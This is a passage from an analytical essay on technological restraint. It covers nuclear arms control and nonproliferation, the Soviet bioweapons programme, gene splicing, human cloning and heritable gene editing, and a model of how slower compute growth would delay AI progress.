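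Policy also played a part, because the American military still wanted very large bombs. In 1957 the head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the country's nuclear bombers, made a 60-megaton bomb the command's top priority. The command expected a test in 1958, but President Eisenhower limited the combined yield of that year's tests to 15 megatons, which ruled it out. In March 1963 the Defense Department formally asked for the most powerful bomb that a B-52 bomber could carry. That summer the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which allowed nuclear tests only underground. The fireball of a 50-megaton bomb is about three miles in radius, and the deepest mine in the world is 2.5 miles deep, so nobody could test such a bomb without breaking the treaty. Wellerstein describes the choice in 1963 as between superbombs and the treaty.

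Still, Wellerstein thinks the two governments gave up huge bombs mainly because such weapons were hard to use, so the end of this trend is weak evidence that states can resist strong military incentives. It is better evidence that a trend line can be a poor guide to what people care about. The size of the largest bomb peaked in 1961, but the arms race continued, and the number of warheads kept rising for another 25 years.

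### How governments limited the spread

The most important agreement is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. It recognises five nuclear states, and every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, those members get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five will work towards disarmament. They must also admit inspectors from the IAEA. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that only North Korea has left the treaty, and that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to it and its inspections. Supporters argue that inspections let governments see what their rivals are doing, which makes cheating riskier and reduces the fear that others are cheating.

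American alliances did as much, and perhaps more. The United States promised to defend allies such as West Germany, Japan and South Korea, with nuclear weapons if necessary, so they had much of the bomb's protection without building one. Gerzhoy, in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, examines West Germany's pursuit of the bomb from 1954 to 1969 and concludes that the United States may have to threaten to abandon an ally as well as promise to defend it. South Korea and Taiwan both started weapons programmes and stopped under American pressure, although each faced a dangerous neighbour.

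In 1976 the United States began to make military and economic support conditional on giving up the bomb. Nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have since, according to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*. Miller, a political scientist, argues that such pressure explains the decline. Sanctions have a poor reputation because they rarely stop a programme that has already begun. Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) attributes this to a selection effect, in which the threat of sanctions deters the most vulnerable countries from starting, so sanctions are mostly imposed on countries better able to withstand them.

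Suppose ten governments consider building a bomb, and eight drop the idea because they depend on American trade and protection. The other two have little to lose, so they go ahead, and sanctions fail to stop them. A researcher who studied only the sanctions the United States imposed would find no successes, even though the threat of sanctions had prevented eight of the ten programmes.

Miller's main evidence is that countries that depended more on the United States were more likely to abstain. But those countries often had an American promise of protection too, so it is hard to separate the effect of the threat from that of the promise. Other policies also changed in the 1970s. In 1974 India tested a device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and the main exporting countries responded by agreeing to restrict sales of sensitive equipment. Any of these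 measures, or all of them together, could have caused the drop in new programmes.

A few countries gave up actual weapons. South Africa secretly built six bombs, then dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited warheads when the Soviet Union broke up, and sent them to Russia by 1996. Bell and colleagues (2023) count this as a success for American persuasion, though it was an easier case than it looks because Moscow had kept control of the launch codes.

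### Did most countries want the bomb at all?

Many countries may have signed the NPT because they had no interest in nuclear weapons. If so, the treaty would look successful even if it changed nothing. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* distinguishes members that never wanted the bomb, members that wanted it but gave it up under pressure, and members where a new government regretted that an earlier one had signed. All of them have a reason to claim that they never wanted it, so researchers cannot reliably tell them apart. Of 13 statistical studies, six found that treaty members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, while seven found mixed results or no clear link.

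Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the best attempt so far to measure the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They estimated how likely each country was to join the treaty in a given year, then compared members with similar non-members. They estimated that non-members had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for members. If these are the chances of starting a programme, about 75% of non-members would start one within 20 years, compared with about 20% of members.

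The first figure cannot apply to the typical country, because no country belonged to the treaty before 1970 and most never tried to build a bomb. The comparison also fails if governments hid their wish for a bomb, because the matched countries would then be less alike than they seemed. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result. The treaty probably reduced the number of attempts, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

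The countries that started programmes and stopped are better evidence than the averages, because they clearly had some interest in nuclear weapons. Sweden and Switzerland explored building them and then stopped, Argentina and Brazil ended their rivalry and opened their nuclear plants to each other's inspectors, and Libya handed over its equipment in 2003. Domestic politics mattered in several of these cases, so foreign pressure was not the only cause.

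The rival explanation, that most governments did not want nuclear weapons, doesn't help the determinists much either. They chose nuclear weapons as the test because the advantage was supposed to be overwhelming. If most governments still did not want them, then a technology's power alone does not make every country adopt it. Germany and Japan could have built a bomb decades ago but haven't. Dafoe's theory, in which rivals must copy whatever makes a competitor stronger, fits the countries that built the bomb much better than those that didn't, since China, India and Pakistan each faced a hostile nuclear power.

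The American government deliberately created a substitute for national nuclear weapons by guaranteeing its allies' security. Dozens of countries have relied on that guarantee instead of a bomb of their own for more than half a century, which contradicts Barnett and his co-authors' description of nuclear weapons as irreplaceable. Determinists could reply, with a lot of truth, that these allies did not really abstain, because they relied on American weapons, but the guarantee still took the place of a national bomb.

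### Where restraint failed

India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the NPT, so they broke no promise by building nuclear weapons, but North Korea had signed it and broke its promise. Christopher Ford, a former American nonproliferation official, recounts that North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993 after being caught with undeclared plutonium work, then suspended the decision. It left in 2003, after American officials confronted it with evidence that it was secretly enriching uranium, and first tested a bomb in 2006. Inspections had exposed the cheating, but other governments could not agree on a way to stop North Korea that was worth the risk of war.

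Iraq also cheated while it was a member. In the 1980s it ran a large secret programme that inspectors missed because they visited only the sites Iraq had declared. Inspectors learned its extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, and the IAEA then sought wider powers to inspect undeclared sites. Iran, another member, had enriched uranium to nearly weapons grade when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025.

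Limits on existing arsenals are now weaker than they have been in decades. New START, the last treaty to cap American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein's podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. President Putin had offered to respect the treaty's main limits for another year, but the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* reports that President Trump declined, saying he would pursue a broader agreement that included China. China has consistently refused such talks on the ground that its arsenal is much smaller. The three presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace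 declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

The number of warheads available for use is already rising. Military stockpiles grew by 131 warheads during 2025, partly because SIPRI revised its estimate for Russia. The stock of retired warheads shrank by 185, so the world total fell by only 54 (SIPRI, 2026). China's arsenal grew from about 600 warheads to 620, and China now has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia. Britain has raised its warhead ceiling from 225 to 260. Kristensen and Korda expect that states may soon add new warheads faster than they dismantle old ones.

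Engineering problems currently hold back some of these plans more than diplomacy does. America's new land-based missile is at least four years late and will cost about 81% more than planned, and Russia's new heavy missile is over eight years late.

### Uranium, plutonium and the Soviet germ programme

A bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to make. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, while weapons-grade uranium is about 90%. An enrichment plant concentrates it and leaves waste that still contains a little, say 0.3%. Because no uranium-235 disappears in the process, the amount of natural uranium needed for each kilogram of product is

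(0.90 − 0.003) / (0.0071 − 0.003) ≈ 220 kilograms

The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for one bomb. That is about 28 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, and producing it takes about six tonnes of natural uranium and a plant with many specialised machines. The IAEA's threshold for plutonium is 8 kilograms. Producing plutonium takes a reactor and a chemical plant to extract it from the used fuel.

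Inspectors can therefore track nuclear material by weighing what enters and leaves each plant, sealing containers and watching them with cameras, and investigating if anything is missing. Exporting countries can refuse to sell the machines, and satellites can spot reactors. These measures may be why civilian nuclear power has not spread the bomb as widely as people feared. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) finds that countries with nuclear energy programmes are no more likely than others to seek or acquire weapons. Such programmes attract monitoring that can expose weapons work and make a country more vulnerable to sanctions.

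The history of biological weapons suggests that a ban without inspections can fail. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans these weapons completely but doesn't provide for inspections. The Soviet Union helped to sponsor it, then secretly expanded its own programme, hiding much of the work in Biopreparat, an agency that supposedly made medicines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992, after defectors had described it.

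The lack of inspections was part of the problem, but inspectors would have had a much harder job than they have with uranium. Germs reproduce, so a programme can start from a small sample, and the tanks used to grow them can also make vaccines. The United States had given up its offensive programme in 1969, but some Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and there was no reliable way to prove them wrong. Because the convention had no inspections and biological weapons need no scarce material, the comparison can't show how much inspections or a scarce material would each have helped.

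Scarce materials can also become easier to produce. Early enrichment plants were enormous and used as much electricity as a city, whereas modern centrifuges fit in an ordinary-looking building. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Because bombs require uranium or plutonium, governments could notice a weapons programme years before the first bomb, but they still had to act on the warning. Supporters of chip export controls hope that advanced chips can give governments similar control over AI.

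### What policy changed

The case supports the claim that the technology would arrive, at least for the world as a whole. The states with the strongest reasons to want the bomb got it, and only South Africa has dismantled an arsenal it built itself. The claim is much weaker for any particular country, since most countries able to build a bomb have not done so.

The evidence counts against the claim that policy cannot change timing. War and public money sped up the development of the first bomb, and pressure from allies has kept South Korea from building one in the roughly 50 years since it began trying. That delay could still end, but it has already lasted most of a lifetime and through many crises in which one more nuclear state could have mattered.

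Outcomes changed too. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, though that could owe more to fear of retaliation or to luck than to any treaty. The treaty's effect on fallout is clearer. In 1958 Sakharov calculated that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere, even by a relatively clean bomb, would cause about 6,600 early deaths worldwide over the next 8,000 years. By that estimate Tsar Bomba alone would eventually kill some 330,000 people. After 1963 the superpowers kept testing and improving their weapons, but the treaty moved their tests underground, where the rock trapped most of the radioactive material. France and China, which had not signed the treaty, kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

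## Gene splicing, human cloning and heritable gene editing

Genetic engineering needs no scarce material, like enriched uranium, that governments could restrict to control the work. A well-equipped university laboratory can splice genes or edit an embryo. Restraint has still had some success, though the outcome differed in each of three cases.

| Technology | Restraint began | Main rules | Penalty | Position in 2026 |
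|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing | 1974 | US research guidelines, 1976 | Loss of federal grants | Routine, with safety review |
| Human reproductive cloning | 1997 | European protocol, 1998; British ban, 2001; UN declaration, 2005 | Up to 10 years in prison in Britain | No confirmed birth |
| Heritable gene editing | 1990s in Europe; international summit, 2015 | US spending rider, 2015; Chinese criminal law, 2021 | Up to 7 years in prison in China | Three reported births; several companies interested |

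### A short pause and lasting rules

In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed how to splice foreign DNA into a bacterium, which then copied the combined, or recombinant, DNA as it multiplied. Some biologists feared that gut bacteria carrying genes for cancer or antibiotic resistance might escape and infect people. In July 1974 eleven scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford and including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off the experiments the eleven found most worrying. There had been no accident, and the letter had no legal force.

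About 140 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what to do next. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the estimated risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few experiments stayed off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's biomedical research, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

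The pause therefore lasted about seven months for most of the affected work, and gene splicing soon became a business. Genentech, a company Boyer co-founded in 1976, made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and American regulators approved it in 1982. The rules did affect how companies and universities competed. A Harvard team that wanted to use the natural human gene needed the highest level of containment and had to borrow a British military laboratory. Genentech built its gene from chemicals, and the strictest rules did not cover genes made this way.

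NIH relaxed the guidelines starting in the late 1970s, as the early fears began to look exaggerated, but committees at American universities still review this kind of research. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried recombinant DNA on patients in Italy and Israel without his university's approval. He lost federal grants for breaking the rules, even though he had done the work abroad.

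Asilomar was an easy case in some ways. Few laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on public money, and no industry yet had anything to lose. It shows that scientists can quickly restrict their own research over a danger that is still hypothetical, though these scientists were not giving up much.

### Thirty years without a cloned person

Scientists in Scotland announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Within two weeks, President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning. The Council of Europe, which then had 40 member states, opened a protocol prohibiting it for signature in January 1998. In 2005 the United Nations General Assembly voted 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, for a non-binding declaration that called on governments to prohibit all human cloning. The United States still has no federal law that specifically bans human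 cloning, although some states ban it.

Courts have had to enforce almost none of this. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes aliens created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned girl but never produced any evidence.

Besides the law, the danger of cloning probably also held people back. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts. In 2018, Chinese scientists reported the first monkeys cloned by the same method. Using cells from a fetus, they put 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers and got two healthy infants. Using cells from adult monkeys, they put 181 embryos into 42 surrogates and got two live births, but both infants soon died. Most people who want a human clone presumably want a copy of someone already born, which is harder than cloning a fetus.

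Animal cloning provides a rough comparison. Breeders clone cattle and polo ponies, and a pet owner can have a dog cloned for about $50,000. The technique kept improving where it was legal and customers would pay for it, so cloning itself was feasible and valuable. But the comparison cannot separate the effect of the law on human cloning from the effect of the danger, because breeders can accept failed pregnancies that no respectable fertility clinic would.

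### He Jiankui and the rule he broke

Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that later generations inherit the change. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Gene-edited babies* says that before 2018 policymakers in dozens of countries had come to agree that it should be off limits. From 2012, CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, made heritable editing much more practical. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that clinical use would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application", as quoted by the BMJ.

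In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed. The summit had drawn the line he crossed fairly clearly, although the National Association of Science Writers' *Heritable consequences* argues that nobody had drawn it explicitly. But the summit had no way to punish people who ignored it. David Baltimore, a biologist who had signed the 1974 letter on gene splicing, called the births "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community".

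China had guidelines against such work but no specific criminal offence, so prosecutors charged He Jiankui with illegal medical practice, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo. Zimmer (2026) reports in the New York Times that He Jiankui describes the three children as healthy, but nobody has independently evaluated them.

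No further births are known, so the restraint has largely held. But attitudes had begun to change. Dickenson et al. (2020) complained that the old consensus against heritable editing had collapsed and that scientists and bioethicists were mostly planning how to proceed.

Technical failure also discouraged anyone who might have followed He Jiankui. In 2020 Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University used CRISPR on embryos with a mutation that causes blindness. The repair failed in about half of them, and some lost a whole chromosome. A careful doctor would have refused to implant such embryos even if it had been legal, so it is hard to say how much of the restraint since 2018 was due to He Jiankui's prison sentence.

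### Embryo editing companies in 2026

That may soon become clearer, because the technique is improving. In June 2026 Egli's team reported results from base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands. The team altered two genes and found none of the extensive damage seen in 2020. Some embryos were still mosaics, with the edit in only some of their cells. This is a serious problem for a clinic, which can safely remove only a few cells for testing and so can't be sure about the rest. The team itself writes that clinical use "remains premature", as the Center for Genetics and Society notes.

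*Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Alexis Komor, a pioneer of genome editing, thinks the experiment may have broken a "gentleman's agreement" among scientists. Nucleus Genomics, a company that screens embryos for fertility patients, will support the next stage of the research. The federal government does not fund the research, so it cannot threaten to withdraw grants as it did with Cline.

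Several companies want to go further. In August 2025, Cathy Tie announced a startup that NPR (2025) called the first company to say publicly that it would try to make gene-edited babies. It closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and Tie started another, Origin Genomics, which says it will work only in the United States. Stein (2026) reports in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that Origin Genomics was testing its technology on cells in September.

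A rival called Preventive has raised $30 million. Its investors include Brian Armstrong, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Oliver Mulherin, the husband of OpenAI's Sam Altman (Fortune, 2025). The Independent reports that Preventive has considered running tests in the United Arab Emirates. A reporter told KQED that Preventive's executives had privately said they had found a couple willing to take part. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, disputes this and says no baby will be born until the company has done enough preclinical research.

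The main American barrier to heritable gene editing is a spending-bill rider of about 100 words. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains that Congress has renewed the rider every year for about a decade, and that it stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering trials with edited embryos. Without the FDA's permission, nobody can legally start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Because the rider expires each year, supporters of editing need only persuade Congress to leave it out once. Patents are another obstacle, because the Broad Institute, which licenses base editing, forbids its licensees to use the technology to alter the human germline.

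Medical demand for heritable gene editing is small. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Editing would help only couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease. Researchers estimated in 2019 that, across 19 single-gene disorders, such couples have fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. At $1 million a birth, the whole industry would take in less than $12 million a year from these births. India may have 200 such couples for one blood disorder, and sub-Saharan Africa may have thousands for sickle cell disease, but few of them could pay much.

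The larger market would be for enhancement. Max Berry, co-founder of Nucleostream, told a meeting in Berkeley in 2025 that heritable editing "is Only for Enhancement", and that most people in the room wanted smarter babies. Nobody can yet use editing to produce them. Hundreds or thousands of genes influence a trait like intelligence, and Egli doubts that anyone can safely change more than about five in one embryo.

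Berry thought that a well-funded group could implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. Three gene therapy organisations estimated that safety research would take "much more than a decade", and *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) describes their proposal for an international ban in the meantime. Their members develop treatments for people already born, and a scandal over edited babies could hurt that business too. But *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) gives reasons against embryo editing that don't depend on the industry's interests, including the lack of medical need and the risk of mosaics.

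### Is one generation long enough to tell?

Barnett and colleagues concede that human cloning looks like a counterexample to their theory. But they argue that cloning's advantages would appear so slowly that one generation of restraint is only weak evidence against the theory.

If a government had begun cloning 1,000 brilliant scientists a year in 2000, only about 2,000 of the clones would be 25 or older by the end of 2026. Nobody knows how many of them would have become scientists, since clones share a person's genes but not their upbringing. A rival country that had refused to take part would hardly have noticed a disadvantage yet. Cloning is therefore weak evidence that countries can resist a technology with quick and overwhelming benefits.

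A long wait weakens the incentive but does not remove it. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a benefit that arrives in 25 years is worth about 30% of its value today. Governments pay for primary schools, whose benefits take similarly long to arrive. If governments had expected a large advantage from cloning, at least one ambitious government might have started. None is known to have done so, which suggests that the expected advantage was small or the taboo was strong, but we cannot tell which from the delay alone.

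Some people also want these technologies for reasons unrelated to national power. Infertile couples and bereaved parents want a child, and would have one within a year. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which organised the meeting where Berry spoke. He told Undark that he hopes a more intelligent next generation will have a better chance of surviving AI, and he wants the technology even though its benefits are at least 20 years away.

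Cloning is therefore some evidence against the broad claim that humanity will develop whatever becomes possible, but little evidence against the narrower claim about quick advantages. Heritable editing could become a better test, because the technique is getting safer and investors are funding it. If danger was the main restraint, edited babies should appear somewhere soon after clinics can reliably avoid mosaics. If laws and norms provided much of the restraint, edited babies should take much longer to appear. Even after a long delay, determinists could fairly point out that embryo screening is a cheap substitute in most medical cases.

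### Lists of technologies left alone

Grace lists cloning among the valuable technologies that people have largely not pursued. The list also includes gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population, and a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. The FDA banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. The ban can't be the only reason there was no vaccine, since none reached the market in the years after it ended.

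Grace also thinks economic forces are weaker than people assume, even when nobody objects to a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial diseases killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone.

In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, looked for cases where someone could have gained from a technology but held back because of harm to others. The paper draws on three detailed studies, covering nuclear power, challenge trials (in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine) and geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Geoengineering might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion, yet opposition from scientists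 and activists has prevented even small experiments.

Geoengineering also shows how a norm can affect a trend. For decades climate scientists treated research on it as taboo. The editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, and according to AI Impacts the number of papers rose more than 20-fold within two years. Such a sharp rise makes it likely that the taboo had been holding research back, although the starting number was small and worry about climate change was growing anyway.

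Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, has compiled the longest list, with about 160 candidates, though many still need analysis. He published a selection in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). The selection includes radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and an early Soviet plan for something like the internet. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

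### Which technologies get a trend line

People who argue from steady trends usually have in mind technologies that kept developing, such as computer chips. An abandoned technology leaves little data to plot. A chart of cloned babies per year would be a flat line at zero, and nobody publishes one. Nagy and colleagues compared cost records that each covered at least ten years, so their sample could not include a technology that people abandoned after three.

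The effect on a sample can be large. Let p be the true share of promising technologies that continue, a the chance that someone charts a technology that continues, and b the chance that someone charts one that stops. Then

share of charted technologies that continued = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

If 60% of technologies continue, and people chart 80% of those but only 5% of the ones that stop, 96% of the charted technologies will have continued. Someone who saw only the charts would conclude that almost nothing can stop a technology, even though 40% stopped. Maas similarly argues that people remember the weapons that governments built and the treaties that failed, but largely forget the weapons that nobody built.

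This bias makes technology in general look more inevitable than it is. It says little about AI in particular, which has obviously not stopped.

Catalogues of restraint have the opposite problem. They are compiled by searching for technologies that people gave up, and some of those were simply bad investments. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to a preference for petrol cars, which were seen as more masculine and better for touring, but the batteries of the time were heavy and had a short range. He also counts an American plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals, but communications satellites soon did the job better. The American defence research agency's decision to drop a programme for thinking machines in the early 1990s may have delayed AI, but it did not prevent it.

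AI Impacts' biggest doubt about its own cases is that nobody knows who would have collected the benefits. Faster Covid vaccines could have been very valuable to society, but the companies might not have earned much more by selling them two months earlier. The estimates are also rough. The summary says that challenge trials could have saved "many thousands of lives", while AI Impacts' catalogue *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that 100,000 to a million lives were lost without them. The catalogue lists human genetic engineering only as a plausible case that AI Impacts has not investigated.

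Measuring how often restraint succeeds requires a count of the attempts as well as the successes, so adding more examples to either side's list won't help. The best entry in Maas's collection has such a count. Between 31 and 38 countries started or considered nuclear weapons programmes, and ten built a bomb, so about 70% did not. That figure overstates how often restraint succeeds, because some of the countries that didn't build a bomb had only looked into the idea.

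### Three difficulties at once

When Grace returned to the subject in 2026, a reader objected that none of her examples combines the three things that make AI hard to stop: a disputed danger, a very large economic cost and a need for many countries to coordinate quickly.

The objection holds for the cases with the best evidence. The danger of gene splicing was disputed and the international response was fast, but there was no industry to shut down. Nuclear power was expensive to abandon and its risks were disputed, but each country could decide for itself. Limits on nuclear weapons required rivals to cooperate, but the danger was clear after Hiroshima.

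However, a missing precedent is weaker evidence than it sounds. If each of the three difficulties appeared independently in half of all cases, only one case in eight would have all three, and a list of nine would contain no such case about 30% of the time. The objection would be stronger if people had tried restraint in cases with all three difficulties and failed. Climate change is the closest example. Many people disputed the danger for years, cutting emissions was expensive, and every large economy had to take part. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990, although they would probably be higher still without climate policy.

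Another reader answered that giving up future gains is easier than damaging the existing economy, and that nobody was proposing to take away today's AI models. Some restraint is also possible when the danger is disputed, since OpenAI briefly paused some of its training in 2026. But future gains are becoming harder to separate from the existing economy, because companies have already borrowed and built in the expectation of better models.

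Maas is cautious about AI for related reasons. He finds that restraint was easier when a technology took long and uncertain development before there was anything to sell, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the idea. Human cloning fits the first and last conditions well. AI companies, by contrast, compete and can sell each new model while they develop the next.

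## How AI progress would respond to slower growth in computing power

AI companies have increased the compute they use about as steadily as their models have improved. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) argues that the growth in compute explains the growth in time horizons. If so, AI progress would slow whenever compute grew more slowly, whether the cause was a shortage of money or a new law. The argument depends on the assumption that a lack of chips, rather than a lack of researchers, limits the pace of research. AI has since made that assumption more doubtful.

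### From compute to time horizon

The theory distinguishes two uses of compute. Training compute, C, goes into making the model that people eventually use. Experimental compute, E, goes into trying out ideas for better training methods. Better methods raise A, the efficiency of the algorithms. If A doubles, a training run achieves what used to take twice as much compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the product of the two, A·C, determines the 50% time horizon in minutes, Y:

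Y = F(A·C)

where F is some smooth function. They also assume that algorithms improve according to a standard economic model of research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

Here dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, t is time in years, and λ and β are positive constants. A larger λ means extra experiments help more, and a larger β means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster as methods improve.

Let g(X) be the growth rate of any quantity X, meaning the yearly change in its natural logarithm. From the equation for Y,

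g(Y) = ε·(g(C) + g(A))

where ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. From the equation for research, A grows at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate is steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, so in the long run

g(A) = (λ/β)·g(E)

Compute has been growing so quickly that algorithms should get most of the way to this steady state within months. Finally, suppose that training and experiments keep the same shares of total compute, K = C + E, so that both grow at the rate g(K). Then

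g(Y) = ε·(1 + λ/β)·g(K)

Time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so ε must have been roughly constant too. If it stays constant, growth in time horizons is proportional to growth in compute.

### How long a slowdown would delay a milestone

Going from a time horizon of one hour to one working month (167 hours) takes about 7.4 doublings. At the 2019–2025 pace of seven months per doubling, that would take about 52 months. If compute grows half as fast, each doubling takes 14 months and the same progress takes about 103 months. Other kinds of slowdown have smaller effects.

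| Change in compute | Growth in time horizon | Time from one hour to one month |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | 52 months |
| All compute grows half as fast | 50% lower | 103 months |
| All compute grows half as fast, but research staff keep growing | About 45% lower | About 94 months |
| Only training compute grows half as fast | About 26% lower | About 70 months |
| Companies lose half their compute once, then growth resumes | Unchanged after the loss | 57 to 59 months |

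The 45% figure comes from a version of the theory in which better algorithms require researchers as well as chips. Whitfill and colleagues used estimates for OpenAI that give researchers a weight of 0.67 and experimental compute a weight of 0.33, with staff growing 1.6-fold a year. Including researchers in the theory changes the result only slightly, because training compute still slows just as much.

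In the same estimates, λ/β is about 0.95, so training and experiments contribute almost equally to progress. A government that limited only the size of training runs would therefore get about half the effect of limiting all compute. It might get less, because companies could move chips from training to experiments. In one calculation, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes a tenth of the compute that OpenAI uses for research and development.

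A single cut that halves computing power puts it one doubling, or five to seven months, behind where it would have been, and that delay stays the same. If computing power instead grows more slowly, the delay increases for as long as the slower growth lasts.

### A test on two families of AI models

As with experience curves, the fact that two trends both follow straight lines is poor evidence that one caused the other. Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked for cases where compute varied but the algorithms did not. Meta trained the several sizes of Llama 3.1 in nearly the same way, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen 2.5. If ε is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic axes should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope for both.

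The researchers had 30 data points, covering a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute. They inferred time horizons from benchmark scores for every model family except Llama, which they ran on METR's own tasks, less carefully than METR usually does. After they removed the average differences between families and benchmarks, a single shared slope accounted for 90.6% of the remaining variation.

The largest models did somewhat worse than the line predicted. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which was too little for the largest. When Whitfill and colleagues counted only the compute that a well-balanced training run would have needed for the same result, R² rose to 0.949. The adjusted slope, ε, was about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

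This is evidence that training compute matters, because the passage of time can't explain a difference between models that a company trained in the same year by the same method. But Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence limited because it comes from only two model families. It also does not test the other half of the theory, that compute used for experiments improves algorithms.

The test may not apply to today's much longer tasks either. In March 2024, a few months before Meta released Llama 3.1, Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models, so a slope measured in that range may not hold for tasks that take days.

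### OpenAI's spending forecast

Whitfill and colleagues applied the theory to OpenAI's forecast of its spending up to 2030. The forecast implies that OpenAI's compute will grow at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. In that case, AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033, whereas it would get there in 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% success, the delay would be seven years. More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows.

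A slightly curved line fits the Llama and Qwen data better than a straight one (R² of 0.972) and implies that each further increase in compute yields a smaller gain. If so, a slowdown in compute growth would delay reaching a one-week time horizon by seven years instead of two.

These dates assume that OpenAI is typical of the leading companies, and that none of them finds a way to make progress with less compute. Because OpenAI expects to increase its compute more slowly, it would also be hard to judge a policy from the trend line alone. If a government capped compute in 2028 and progress then slowed, some of the slowdown would have happened anyway.

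### A slope that policy could change

On this theory, the trend line is straight because companies increased their compute steadily, so a policy that changed how fast compute grows would change its slope. People who cite the line as evidence that policy is powerless have to reject the theory or argue that no policy could affect how much compute companies get.

Barnett and colleagues come close to accepting the theory when they point out that enough compute to train GPT-4 first existed around 2020 and that OpenAI trained it only two years later. The prerequisite in their example is a quantity of chips. If the available compute had grown half as fast from 2015, it would have reached its 2020 level in 2025, and by their reasoning GPT-4 would have arrived in about 2027.

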